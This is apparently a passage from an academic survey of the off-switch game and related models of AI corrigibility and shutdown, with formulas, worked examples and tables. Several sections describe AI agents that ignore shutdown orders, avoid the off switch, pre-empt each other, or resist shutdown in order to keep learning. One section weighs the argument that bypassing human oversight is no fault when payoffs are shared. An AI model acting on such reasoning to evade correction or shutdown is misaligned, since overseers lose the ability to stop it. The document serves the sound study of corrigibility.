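where β measures how noisy her decisions are. If β is 1, she allows an action worth +1 about 73 per cent of the time and an action worth +5 more than 99 per cent of the time. As β approaches zero she becomes fully rational, and as it grows her decisions approach coin tosses.

Suppose that the AI's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Theorem 2 of the paper gives the AI's incentive to wait as

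Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, which measures how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow an action as its payoff rises. C is the event that she overrules what the AI would have done alone, either by stopping an action the AI expects to be good or by allowing one it expects to be bad.

The formula is a version of the earlier comparison with lightning. The first term is the covariance between the human's permission and the payoff, which equals σ² times the average slope when the payoff follows a bell curve. The second term is what the AI would lose if lightning stopped it as often as the human does.

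Take an AI with μ = 1 and σ = 1, which would get 1 on average by acting alone.

| β | σ² E[π′(U)] | \|μ\| Pr(C) | Δ | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.240 | 0.181 | +0.059 | wait |
| 1 | 0.178 | 0.303 | −0.125 | act |

The noisier human is worse on both counts. She overrules the AI more often, and her decisions depend less on the payoff.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found a simple rule for when Δ changes sign. With this kind of human and a bell-curve belief, waiting is optimal exactly when

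|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

For μ = 1 and σ = 1, the limit on the right is 2 when β is 0.25 and 0.5 when β is 1, which agrees with the table.

The proof is short. Suppose μ is positive, so that the alternative to waiting is to act.

1. Waiting changes the outcome only when the human says no, so Δ = −E[U / (e^(U/β) + 1)].
2. The fraction inside the average equals e^(−U/2β) times U / (e^(U/2β) + e^(−U/2β)).
3. Multiplying a bell curve by e^(−U/2β) gives the same curve with its mean moved down by σ²/(2β), apart from a positive constant.
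4. The remaining fraction has opposite values at U and −U, so its average over the moved curve has the same sign as the new mean, μ − σ²/(2β). Δ has the opposite sign.

The remaining case, where μ is negative, follows by symmetry, because reversing the sign of every payoff leaves Δ unchanged and swaps acting with self-shutdown. Exchanging the two payoff functions played a similar role in the partially observable game.

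As β shrinks to zero, the limit grows without bound, and the AI defers whatever mean it expects. As σ shrinks to zero, so does the limit, which fits the earlier point that an AI sure of a good action should bypass a human who might make a mistake. Since the limit depends on the square of σ, doubling the AI's uncertainty lets it defer at four times the mean. (All of this assumes that the AI's beliefs about the payoff are sound. A wrong prior is a separate problem.)

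### Mistakes that don't depend on the stakes

The rule also depends on the model of error, which assumes that the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If every payoff in the example with β = 1 were ten times larger, μ and σ would both be 10 and the limit would rise to 50, so the AI would wait.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* uses a more general model, in which the human makes the right choice with some probability that can depend on whether the action is good or bad. Let r₊ be the chance that she allows a good action and r₋ the chance that she stops a bad one. Waiting is then worth

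P(U ≥ 0) × r₊ × E[U | U ≥ 0] + P(U < 0) × (1 − r₋) × E[U | U < 0]

Whatever the AI believes about U, its best choice depends on only five numbers: the chance that the human judges a good action correctly, the chance that she judges a bad one correctly, the probability that the action is good, and the average payoffs of good and bad actions. Acting beats waiting when the benefit lost through her mistaken refusals exceeds the harm that her correct refusals prevent. The paper's main theorem has r₋ where the formula needs 1 − r₋, but the last line of its proof is correct.

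In the earlier example where U is +10 or −8 with equal chance, a human who stops every bad action can refuse up to 80 per cent of the good ones before the AI does better by acting alone. She can make far fewer errors if the AI is confident. If it puts 99 per cent on +10, and she is equally reliable with good and bad actions, she has to be right more than 99.2 per cent of the time for the AI to do better by deferring to her. For the bell curve with μ = 1 and σ = 1, the figure is about 93 per cent. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten would not change either figure.

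So it matters whether a supervisor's mistakes come from indifference or from not understanding the proposal. Higher stakes may make an indifferent supervisor more careful, but they don't help one who lacks the understanding to judge, such as a toddler in a car on a dangerous road.

The paper treats a mistaken human as rationally maximising the opposite of her true payoff, so that both players remain formally rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* criticises this as counterintuitive. The criticism is fair as a point about human psychology, but the assumption doesn't affect the calculation, which uses only the probability of a wrong answer.

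In the signalling version, the human's signal is a list of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. The AI then decides whether to make a new recipe, keep the old one or ask her. Random noise affects both her comparisons and her final decision. As in the 2017 game, an AI that is certain of her preferences never defers to a noisy human, but an uncertain one might.

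A second model in the paper replaces the noise with a limit on what the human can tell apart. She reliably picks the better of two options if they differ by more than this limit. Otherwise she can't choose between them, and the model subtracts a small penalty for her indecision. Even an AI that is certain of her preferences can defer without loss when the options differ by more than the limit. Its deference fails only when they differ by less, and then a wrong choice does little harm.

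The paper also reports 1,000 simulations in which an AI learned the human's preferences from 30 noisy comparisons. An AI that kept only its single best estimate of those preferences never deferred. Three methods that also estimated how wrong that estimate might be produced broadly similar decisions, including some to defer. The theory predicts this, because an AI that doesn't represent the chance that it is wrong calculates no benefit from deferring.

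### Questions that cost something

Each question uses scarce human attention, and waiting for an answer takes time. If each question lowers the shared payoff by c, the AI should ask only if Δ is greater than c, even when the human is perfectly rational.

In the example with +10 or −8 at equal odds, Δ is 4, so the AI would ask as long as asking lowered the payoff by less than 4. If it is 99 per cent sure of +10, Δ is 0.08, and it stops asking if a question lowers the payoff by 0.1. An AI that learns about the human's preferences therefore tends to ask less over time. If the AI's belief is a bell curve with a mean of 1 and the human is rational, asking gains 0.083 when σ is 1 and 0.004 when σ is 0.5. If a question lowers the payoff by 0.01, the AI asks in the first case and acts without asking in the second.

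When the AI is indifferent between waiting and its best alternative, Δ is zero and any positive cost ends deference. This happens in the 2017 game when the AI already knows the payoff. The signalling paper reaches the same result with message costs, where an AI with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human. It advises a human who values the off switch not to penalise messages to the AI. But much of the cost would remain without a penalty, because someone still has to read the proposal and think about it.

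The same problem affects some of the reassuring results about private information. When both players can make full reports, always waiting ties with never waiting, but never waiting is strictly better once asking a question reduces the shared payoff by any amount c. The designer can still require the AI to ask, but the pair then loses c each time. That loss may be worth accepting, and here it is at least easy to calculate.

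An assistant that asked permission before opening each email would be safe but nearly useless. Acting without asking is also less serious than disabling an off switch, since an AI might do routine work without asking and still stop when told to. In the off-switch game, the two are a single move, because the human can intervene only if the AI asks first.

### A hundred rounds instead of one

Over many rounds, doing nothing is no longer equivalent to switching off, because an AI that is off can't try anything else.

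Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the AI can propose either of two actions. Each action has a fixed value per use, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and is known only to the human. The first action is worth −1 and the second +1. The human can only allow a proposed action or order a shutdown. The AI proposes the first action, and the human orders a shutdown.

If the AI obeys the order to shut down, the remaining payoff is zero. If it stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round and then proposes the second action, there is a 50% chance that the human will approve it and that they will earn 1 in each of the remaining 99 rounds. The expected payoff from staying on is therefore 49.5, so an AI that maximises the shared payoff ignores the order.

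The AI doesn't take the action that the human refused, and she is better off because it disobeys her order to shut down. The problem is that her only way to refuse a proposed action is to order a shutdown, so the AI has good reason to treat the order as a rejection of that action alone.

A third reply, "wait", fixes this by letting the human reject the proposal but keep the AI on. A rational human will use it whenever another action is worth proposing, so the AI can infer from a shutdown order that nothing else is worth doing, and it loses nothing by obeying.

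It gains nothing by obeying either, however, so this is another tie that a small change can break. Suppose that one time in ten the human orders a shutdown when she should have said "wait". After such an order, the chance that the second action is good is

(½ × 0.1) / (½ × 0.1 + ½ × 1) = 1/11

If the AI expects the human's next answer to be correct, staying on to ask about the second action is worth 99/11 = 9. The AI therefore ignores the shutdown order, even though it thinks there is a 10/11 chance that she was right to give it. A lower error rate reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. In a longer game, an AI stands to lose more by obeying a mistaken order.

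Designers could try to prevent mistakes by having the human approve only small steps, which are easy to judge. But if each question lowers the shared payoff by 0.1, approving 100 steps one at a time lowers it by 10. Approving the whole plan at once lowers it by only 0.1, but long plans are harder to assess, so her answer is more likely to be wrong. The AI may therefore do best to ask about only some of the steps.

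*The Oversight Game* (2025) also studies oversight over many steps, but it does not rely on the AI being uncertain about the human's preferences. Any reason the AI has to defer in such a model must therefore differ from the one given in the 2017 paper.

Repetition can also help. In Tong's warehouse example, an operator who infers nothing from the fact that the robot asked would approve the fast retrieval even on a damaged shelf, so in a single round the robot gains nothing by asking. If the same hidden damage persists over many rounds, the operator learns about it from accidents. A damaged bracket leads to a toppled stack or a dropped item 90 per cent of the time and a sound one never does, so one accident is enough to show the operator that the bracket is damaged.

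The robot can also teach the operator without an accident. It can ask her about damage even when asking lowers the payoff in that round and it expects her to let it continue, because she will take the warning into account from the next round on. Tong shows that asking about damage in every round is better than never asking if the chance that the operator would want to stop exceeds a certain threshold. This is the one-round threshold of about 12 per cent divided by the discount factor, which is the weight on a payoff one round later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the result is about 13 per cent.

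### Several AIs and one human

Agrawal and colleagues ask whether AIs that would each defer to a human when acting alone still defer when acting alongside each other. In their example, two AI agents at a firm each control a different advertising campaign, and can launch it, scrap it or leave the decision to a marketing manager. If only one campaign runs, the firm earns that campaign's payoff. If both run, they split the budget, and the firm earns 0.4 times the first campaign's payoff plus 0.6 times the second's.

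The manager knows the true payoffs but makes noisy choices, with β = 1. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Everyone's payoff is the firm's actual profit, but the agents disagree about what it will be. Each cell in this table lists agent 1's expected payoff first and agent 2's second.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
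|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 prefers waiting, by 0.49 to 0.48, and the same is true with the agents reversed. But if both are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching its campaign. Agent 2 then does better by launching too, because it expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting. Both launching is the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises, although each agent expects less from it than from both waiting.

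Agrawal and colleagues explain this as pre-emption. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to do badly. Their "marginal contribution principle" makes this precise. When the other agent acts, an agent should defer exactly when it would defer in a one-agent game whose payoff is the difference its own action makes.

For agent 1 alone, the mean is 0.48 and the variance is 1. The mean is below the Gaussian limit of 0.5, so the agent waits. If campaign 2 is already running, adding campaign 1 changes the payoff by 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns. Agent 1 expects this change to be 0.38, with a variance of 0.32. The limit falls to 0.16, so the agent acts. Sharing the budget reduces its uncertainty much more than its expected gain.

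None of this would happen with a rational manager. She would run the other campaign alone only if that were her most profitable option, so leaving her that option could do no harm. Agrawal and colleagues show that when the agents know all the payoffs and the human is rational, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, whatever the other agent does. The same holds when the agents are uncertain about the payoffs, whatever their beliefs, because waiting is at least as good for every possible set of payoffs and therefore also on average.

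Even with a noisy human, deference carries over to the group if the joint payoff is the sum of the separate payoffs. The human then decides about each action as if the others didn't exist, and the other agents' contributions cancel out when an agent compares its options. Any number of agents that each strictly prefer to wait when alone will also wait when together.

It can fail when the actions interact. Suppose two agents with σ = 1 and β = 1 each expect 0.4 from their own action, below the limit of 0.5. If doing both actions brings a bonus of 0.15, each agent contributes 0.55 by acting when the other acts, so both acting becomes an equilibrium. This failure can occur even when the agents agree completely about the payoffs.

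Slight departures from the additive case break the result only for agents already close to the limit. Agrawal and colleagues omit this condition when they call the case "knife-edge" and say that even slight departures break the result. An agent that expects 0 from its action would still defer when the other acts unless the bonus were above 0.5. How much deference survives depends on how strongly the actions interact and how near each agent is to acting alone.

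The earlier paper *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models two agents that can each choose between two actions or ask a human to choose for them. The human is right with some fixed probability, and the agents are unsure which of two games they are playing. When both games have common payoffs, both agents ask the human for some range of beliefs and human reliability. When one of the games puts the agents in conflict, there are also regions where an agent asks more often as the human becomes less reliable. The agents' payoffs in that game always add up to 5, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and the result doesn't show that AIs with a common payoff would defer more to less reliable humans.

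## Whether bypassing the off switch is a fault when payoffs are shared

In the File Deletion Game, an AI that runs legacy code without asking raises the human's own expected payoff from 1 to 7/4. Someone could reasonably deny that there is anything here to fix:

1. The common payoff is the human's own and covers everything she wants from the outcome.
2. The human and the AI follow an optimal policy pair, so no other pair of policies would give her a higher expected payoff.
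3. Behaviour that gives her the highest expected payoff is not a fault.

If all three are true, an AI that bypasses the off switch under an optimal pair has done nothing wrong.

### What obedience costs

The human would agree to the bypass in advance, which strengthens this argument. She would choose an AI that follows the optimal plan over one that always asks. She is like a manager who tells an assistant to handle one kind of case alone and bring her the rest. The assistant isn't insubordinate for following that instruction, and the manager would soon tire of an assistant who wanted approval for every minor action.

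*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines how much payoff is lost when a robot always obeys. In its model, the human gives the robot an order in every round, and the robot decides whether to follow it. Both receive the same payoff, but only the human knows her preferences. The paper compares a robot that always obeys with one that estimates her preferences from all her orders so far and takes the action that looks best. If its model of her is correct, the second robot does at least as well on average as the first, because it can always choose to follow the order.

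If the human is rational, the two robots behave identically. If she makes mistakes, the estimating robot eventually does better, and all of its gains come from rounds in which it disobeys. In the long run it follows her orders only when they are the best she could have given. The more mistakes she makes, the more it eventually gains, but it learns more slowly because her orders reveal less about what she wants.

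In this model, obedience lowers the shared payoff only because the human makes mistakes, since she sees everything the robot sees. In the File Deletion Game, she makes no mistakes but lacks information, and always asking her still lowers the payoff by 3/4. A real supervisor may both make mistakes and lack information, so strict obedience could lower the payoff more than either model suggests.

### When the payoff is wrong

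Garber and colleagues reply that the payoff in the game may leave out some of what the human wants. It may be only the function that comes closest to describing what she acts to maximise, and most mathematical forms for a payoff can't express some of people's more complex preferences. An AI that avoids shutdown to maximise such a payoff may be acting against her wishes as a whole.

The AI may also have a number wrong. Suppose it believes that legacy code on version 2.0 does damage worth 1, when the true figure is 9. It runs legacy code without asking, as before, and the human still approves modern code on version 2.0. The expected payoff is (3 − 9 + 0 + 5)/4 = −1/4. If the AI always asked a human who knew the true figure, she would refuse on both versions and get 0.

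| | Damage is 1 | Damage is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| AI follows the supposed best plan | 7/4 | −1/4 |
| AI always asks, and the human knows the damage | 1 | 0 |
| AI always asks, and the human believes the damage is 1 | 1 | −1 |

The last row shows that asking helps only if the human knows what the AI has missed. If she shares its mistake, asking makes the outcome worse, because she approves legacy code on the version where it does damage. Even if she is well informed, always asking beats the supposed best plan only when the error is large, with true damage of more than 8.

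An AI that knew its figure might be wrong could allow for this by treating the damage as another fact that only the human can see. Errors that the AI doesn't suspect are harder to deal with. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built a series of examples around one such error. The AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth +2 or −50 with equal chance, and only the human knows which. One time in ten, a programmer gets a sign wrong, so the AI believes the risky action is worth +2 or +54. An AI with this error takes the risky action whatever the human tells it, because it believes either outcome is better than the safe action.

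The error coincides with the −50 in 5 per cent of cases, which lowers the expected payoff by 2.5. Even with the best possible results in the other 95 per cent, the expected payoff is −1.05. Carey then gives the human a chance to order a shutdown before the risky action does any harm, and tries several designs.

| Design | What an AI with the error does | What the human can expect at best |
|---|---|---|
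| The AI decides whether to obey a shutdown order | ignores the order | a loss |
| Its code forces it to obey | shuts down | at least 0.9 |
| Forced to obey, but able to avoid the point where the order can reach it | avoids that point | a loss |
| The same, with a reward of 100 for shutting down | shuts down, as does an AI without the error | 0 |
| The same, with a shutdown reward equal to what the AI expects from carrying on, and a gain of 0.01 for avoiding the point | avoids that point | a loss |

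In the last design, the AI would let the human switch it off if bypassing the off switch lowered its payoff by 0.01 instead of raising it by 0.01. Carey thinks a small gain is as realistic as a small loss, because the AI might find another use for the parts of the shutdown button. Together, the four failed designs violate every requirement that Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible agent.

The games in Carey's examples no longer have a common payoff, so they aren't evidence against an AI that does share the human's payoff. But the designers in these examples meant to build a common payoff and believe they have. An off switch is meant for cases where other safeguards have failed, so Carey argues that it should depend on a small module, simple enough for people to verify, that works even if the prior or the payoff function contains serious errors.

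### An AI with nothing left to learn

In the 2017 game the AI defers because it is uncertain, but a capable AI will become less uncertain as it learns. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, illustrates this difficulty with an example. Suppose an AI thinks that one of three goals is right and that people know which. It starts to pursue goal 1, then sees its programmers walking towards the off switch. It infers that goal 1 is wrong and that goals 2 and 3 are equally likely.

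With invented numbers, a compromise between goals 2 and 3 might score 4 on whichever is right, while people would score 7 by pursuing the right goal themselves once the AI is off. Shutting down is better than compromising. But the AI could score 10 if it knew the right goal, and it can find out by watching people. Its best option is therefore to avoid shutdown, learn which goal is right, and then pursue it.

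This option isn't available in the 2017 game because the AI is assumed to have no other way to learn about the payoff. Without that assumption, the AI eventually reaches a point where it learns nothing new from a shutdown order, so it has no reason to obey. If it can foresee that point, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

If the right goal is among the three, people should be glad that the AI resisted, since they get 10 instead of 7. But if it isn't, the AI grows confident in a wrong goal and has no reason to give way when people try to stop it. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the comic example of an AI that plans to tile the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, but learning about colours would never make it doubt that it should make paperclips.

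If a designer made the AI believe that it can't discover the right goal by watching people, the AI would also have to believe that their behaviour doesn't depend on that goal. It would then have no reason to expect them to do well once it is off. According to Arbital, as of 2017 nobody had proposed a formal starting point from which an AI would reliably learn the right goal. The difficulty is therefore certainty reached from a flawed starting point, more than certainty itself.

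### When the two players miss the best plan

The argument also assumes that the human and the AI follow an optimal pair of policies. Such a pair is very hard to compute in large games, and Garber and colleagues point out that their results may not apply to learning algorithms that fail to find one.

Two players can each choose an optimal plan and still do badly together if they choose different ones. In the game with two random numbers, the payoff for acting is +2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. In one optimal plan, the AI acts on a 1 and asks on a 2, and the human says yes only on a 1. Swapping 1 and 2 throughout gives another optimal plan. The expected payoff is 3/4 if both players follow the same plan. But if the AI follows one and the human follows the other, the action happens in both cases where the numbers match and in only one of the two where they differ, so the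 expected payoff is (2 − 1 − 1)/4 = 0.

Always asking would be safer here, because the human would need to know only that the AI always asks, and she could then earn 1/2 by always saying yes. The optimal plan earns 1/4 more than this if the players coordinate and 1/2 less if they don't, so it is worth attempting only if they have at least a two-thirds chance of choosing the same plan.

### Whether deference matters apart from the payoff

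Even if the payoff is right and the players coordinate perfectly, the human might still mind being bypassed, much as a patient might object to being given the best available treatment without consent. The off-switch game can't represent this objection because its payoffs depend on whether the action happens and not on who decided.

Adding such a preference can make the AI switch itself off instead of asking. Suppose that each time the AI runs code without asking in the File Deletion Game, it bothers the human as much as a loss of k. The plan with the bypass is then worth 7/4 − k/2. Once k is above 1, the best plan is for the AI to switch itself off when it sees legacy code, which is worth 5/4. Always asking is worth 1, and becomes the best plan only if k is above 3/2 and the human also minds, by more than 1/2, each time the AI drops a proposal without telling her.

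Anyone who defends the bypass can accept all of this, since it only adds something to the payoff. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, take a different approach and list conditions on how the AI and the human behave:

- Obedience: the AI shuts down whenever the human tells it to, even in situations where she would not normally do so.
- Vigilance: the human orders a shutdown whenever, on the information she has, letting the AI continue would be worse. The AI has to make sure that she does, so it can't use threats or lies to put her off.
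- Caution: shutting the AI down does no harm on average, so the AI can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

Carey and Everitt call an AI that meets all three conditions "shutdown instructable", and they prove that its expected payoff for the human is at least zero. A "shutdown aligned" AI, by contrast, shuts down whenever it should, whether or not it obeys. In their example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she tells it, which happens to be what she really wants. The chatbot is shutdown aligned, but if she came to care only about being obeyed, its expected payoff for her would be −1, compared with 0 for shutting it down.

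The optimal plan in the File Deletion Game has a similar flaw. Suppose the human bases her answer on the version number alone. Under the plan, the average payoff is 3/2 on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so she doesn't need to stop the AI on either version, and stopping it would do no harm. The plan thus meets the vigilance and caution conditions and even counts as shutdown aligned. It fails only on obedience, because legacy code runs on version 1.0 even though her answer for that version is no.

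Carey and Everitt care about obedience because the human might turn out to want something else. They prove that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if, for every change in her values and behaviour that leaves her vigilant, it would do at least as well as it would by shutting down. Suppose that her payoff from legacy code on version 2.0 became −9, and that she now said no on both versions. The AI would still run legacy code, for an expected payoff of (3 − 9)/4 = −3/2, while shutting down would give 0.

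These conditions are hard to apply because vigilance and caution both depend on what is really good for the human. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who knew what that was could build an AI to pursue it directly and would have much less use for instructions.

Thornley's requirements avoid this difficulty by leaving out the human's payoff. They are close to those of Soares and colleagues, including the ban on preventing or causing a press of the button. His first theorem, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* sets it out, concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. The theorem assumes that the agent has transitive preferences that don't depend on which other options are available, plans by working backwards from later choices, and doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. It also assumes two conditions on how the agent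 ranks gambles. Such an agent reliably prevents the press if it prefers what it expects without one, and reliably causes it if it prefers what it expects with one.

An AI that maximises a shared payoff usually has a preference about whether it is shut down. It bypasses the human in the File Deletion Game and switches itself off in the reversed version. By Thornley's standard, both would be faults, however well they serve the human.

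*Revisiting the shutdown problem* proposes a weaker standard, under which an agent should obey shutdown requests, and not try to prevent them, in specified circumstances. For arguments about existential risk, those are when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The agent may encourage its own shutdown, since that could be right if it is about to cause a disaster. By this standard, neither version of the File Deletion Game contains a fault, because nothing in them comes close to a catastrophe.

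The paper's argument against reading too much into Thornley's theorem resembles the reasoning in the 2017 game. If people can ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button, an urgent request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also dislike tampering with the button after they have asked it to stop. It may therefore comply even if it would otherwise prefer to continue, as a dog may drop food it wants to eat when told to.

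The paper also warns of a "safety tax", the performance that designers give up for safety. One of its examples is a method that trains agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. In a simple game where pressing a button extends play from two steps to five, such an agent presses the button only some of the time, so it collects fewer coins on average than an agent that always presses it. In the File Deletion Game, the 3/4 that the human loses if the AI always asks is the same kind of tax.

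### How far to trust the AI's model of the payoff

The dispute is mainly about how likely the AI is to be wrong about the payoff, and how badly. Few people on either side would insist on strict obedience from an AI they knew had the right payoff, and hardly anyone wants an AI to bypass people in pursuit of the wrong one.

In the File Deletion Game, suppose the designers think there is a chance p that legacy code on version 2.0 does damage of 9, although the AI is sure that the damage is 1. The human would know the true figure. The supposed best plan then has an expected payoff of 7/4 − 2p and always asking has one of 1 − p, so always asking is better only if p is above 75 per cent. If the damage might be 49, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and if it might be 999, to about 0.3 per cent. Someone who thinks the AI is almost always right can therefore still want it to defer if the remaining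 errors could be catastrophic.

Estimates of how likely such errors are depend on how well training carries over to new situations. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that an AI is equally likely to have learned any payoff function that would have made it behave perfectly in training. For any such function that favours shutting down in a new situation, swapping the value of being off with the value of a state that the AI can keep returning to gives another function that fits the training equally well and, if the AI is patient enough, favours staying on. If there are many such states, most of the functions that the AI might have learned favour staying on.

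The paper rejects the assumption that all the functions are equally likely, arguing that current systems apply what they have learned to new cases. An AI that has learned not to steal a garden snake, for example, is unlikely to steal an albino one. This is a good reason to doubt the assumption, but it doesn't show that the chance of a serious error is below 0.3 per cent or any other particular threshold.

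In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot obeyed too little if its model left out something the human cared about, and it could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included everything the human cared about, plus some irrelevant things, obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make sure robots err on the side of obedience.

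They also propose a way for the robot to detect when its model leaves something out. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether the preferences it would infer from each order alone would lead it to choose the same action. If they often wouldn't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot goes on obeying. In their simulations, this improved the results when the model was incomplete and did no harm when it was complete.

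Carey describes an error that this kind of check would miss. Suppose the human always orders the better of two actions, but the robot can't tell them apart and always performs the worse one. The robot appears to predict her orders perfectly, so it passes the check and then performs the worse action in every later round. If the better action is to shut down, the robot will ignore every shutdown order from then on.

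## Ways to design an AI that defers, and what they cost

A designer who wants the human to keep the final say can require the AI to wait, whatever it sees. The loss from always deferring is the best expected payoff the two players could reach without this requirement, minus the best they can reach with it.

Garber and colleagues advise designers to weigh deference against payoff for each use of a system. The payoff lost by always deferring measures this tradeoff. Most of the values in the last two columns of this table are new calculations from the payoffs in their paper.

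| Game | Best expected payoff | Best if the AI must wait | Cost of always deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| File Deletion Game | 7/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Three versions, human sees first digit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three versions, human sees full number | 4/3 | 7/6 | 1/6 |
| Bug fixing, AI sees few bugs or more than a few | 5/3 | 3/2 | 1/6 |
| Bug fixing, AI sees few, some or many bugs | 11/6 | 3/2 | 1/3 |

Once the AI has to wait, giving the human more information never hurts. The action happens exactly when she says yes, so she decides alone and can ignore any detail she has no use for. In the payoff table, more information splits one row into two. If the two parts have totals x and y, she could get max(0, x + y) before the split and can get max(0, x) + max(0, y) after it, which is never less.

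In the version example, when the human sees only the digit 1, the payoffs add up to −3, so she refuses. When she sees the full number, the total is −4 for version 1.0 and +1 for version 1.1, so she refuses only version 1.0, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 7/6. The AI asks every time in both cases, so the odd result in which it stopped asking about code A can't occur.

Requiring the AI to ask every time also protects a human who ignores what the AI's choice reveals. In an earlier example, such a human did worse when she could tell the numbers 1 and 2 apart, because the AI had been choosing its questions to suit a human who couldn't. Under this rule, being able to tell them apart raises her expected payoff from 1/6 to 1/3.

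The payoff lost by following the rule is less predictable. In the version example, the loss is 0 when the human sees nothing, 0 when they see the first digit, 1/6 when they see the full number, and 0 again when they also see the code type. When the AI learns more, the loss can only rise or stay the same. An AI that always waits and sends no messages makes no use of what it sees, so its knowledge adds nothing to the payoff under the rule but may raise the best payoff without it. In the bug-fixing example, the loss rises from 0 for an AI that sees nothing to 1/6 and then 1/3 as the AI sees more. A rule of always asking therefore loses more payoff as AI systems learn more, unless they can pass on what they know.

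### Making the AI less certain

The 2017 paper's remedy is to ensure the AI is uncertain about the human's payoff. This keeps the rules of the off-switch game and changes only what the AI believes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who programs a robot for an unknown customer. The designer knows roughly how customers' preferences vary, and the robot will get a noisy indication of what its own customer wants. The designer could program the robot to treat that indication as less reliable than it is. In their calculations, this made the robot defer more, but the robot was most valuable to the customer when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Any further uncertainty reduced that value, more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

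An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose one of two actions is worth +10 and the other −8, and the AI's evidence identifies the good one 90 per cent of the time. A well-calibrated AI proposes the action its evidence favours, and a rational human allows it only if it is good, so the expected payoff is 9. If the AI ignores the evidence and proposes an action at random, the expected payoff is 5.

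| | Expected payoff from waiting | Incentive to wait (Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| Two actions, AI uses its evidence | 9 | 0.8 |
| Two actions, AI ignores it | 5 | 4 |
| Ten actions, one good, AI uses its evidence | 9 | 0.8 |
| Ten actions, one good, AI ignores it | 1 | 1 |

With ten actions, the designer gives up eight points of payoff for a small increase in Δ. The human can veto a bad proposal but can't turn it into a good one.

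Too much uncertainty can also make the AI defer to someone it shouldn't. In the earlier example of a noisy human with β = 1, waiting instead of acting would have lowered the AI's payoff by 0.125 when its belief had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the designer makes the AI believe that the standard deviation is 2, it waits and loses that 0.125.

Making an AI more uncertain also does little to solve the problems that private information causes. In the File Deletion Game, the AI that runs legacy code already thinks the code will fail half the time. An AI designed to disregard part of its evidence behaves like one with a blurred view, and in the bug-fixing example, blurring the AI's view made it ask less.

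### Rewarding deference separately

Nayebi changes the AI's objective so that it no longer maximises only the shared payoff. In this version of the partially observable game, the AI can send a message along with its question, and it has five objectives, in order of priority:

1. Deference, U₁: +1 if the AI waits, −1 if it acts or switches itself off.
2. Access to the switch, U₂: 0 if the AI leaves the chance that the off switch works unchanged, and down to −1 if it changes it.
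3. Truthfulness, U₃: +1 if everything in its messages is true, −1 if anything is false.
4. Low impact, U₄: 0 if its behaviour leaves a set of other measures unchanged, such as the power supply, and down to −1 if it changes them.
5. Usefulness, U₅: the ordinary payoff, which lies between −B and B.

The AI maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. The weights are positive, each is smaller than the one before, and they satisfy three further conditions:

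α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/|c|)α₅

Here c is the smallest possible penalty for impact other than zero. Theorem 1 states that an optimal AI then always waits, leaves the switch alone, sends only true messages, and minimizes its impact. It pursues usefulness only within those limits.

The proof that the AI waits compares any plan in which it sometimes acts or switches itself off with the same plan changed to wait instead. The change gains 2α₁ for deference and loses at most 2α₃ for truthfulness, α₄ for impact and 2Bα₅ for usefulness. The first condition makes the gain larger than these losses combined. The argument does not depend on what either player knows or on how well the human answers.

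In the File Deletion Game, where B is 5, the weights 23, 13, 12, 11 and 1 satisfy all the conditions if the impact penalty is always either 0 or −1. If the AI sees legacy code and the human would answer as in the optimal plan, asking instead of acting loses 3/2 in usefulness and gains 46 for deference. A bonus of just over 3/2 per question would be enough to make always asking the best plan in this game. Nayebi's weights are much larger because they have to work in every game with payoffs between −5 and 5.

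Most of the deference in the theorem is therefore built in, because the first objective rewards waiting more than anything else could. The theorem's conclusion that the AI waits would hold equally well for an AI that could only wait. Nayebi correctly points out that the design avoids Garber and colleagues' reversals whatever the players know, but so does a fixed rule of always waiting. The AI's private information still gives it a reason to bypass the human, but the reward for deference outweighs that reason. Without informative messages, the loss from always deferring is still 3/4. The AI also defers to a human whose answers are usually wrong, such as the toddler in the driverless car.

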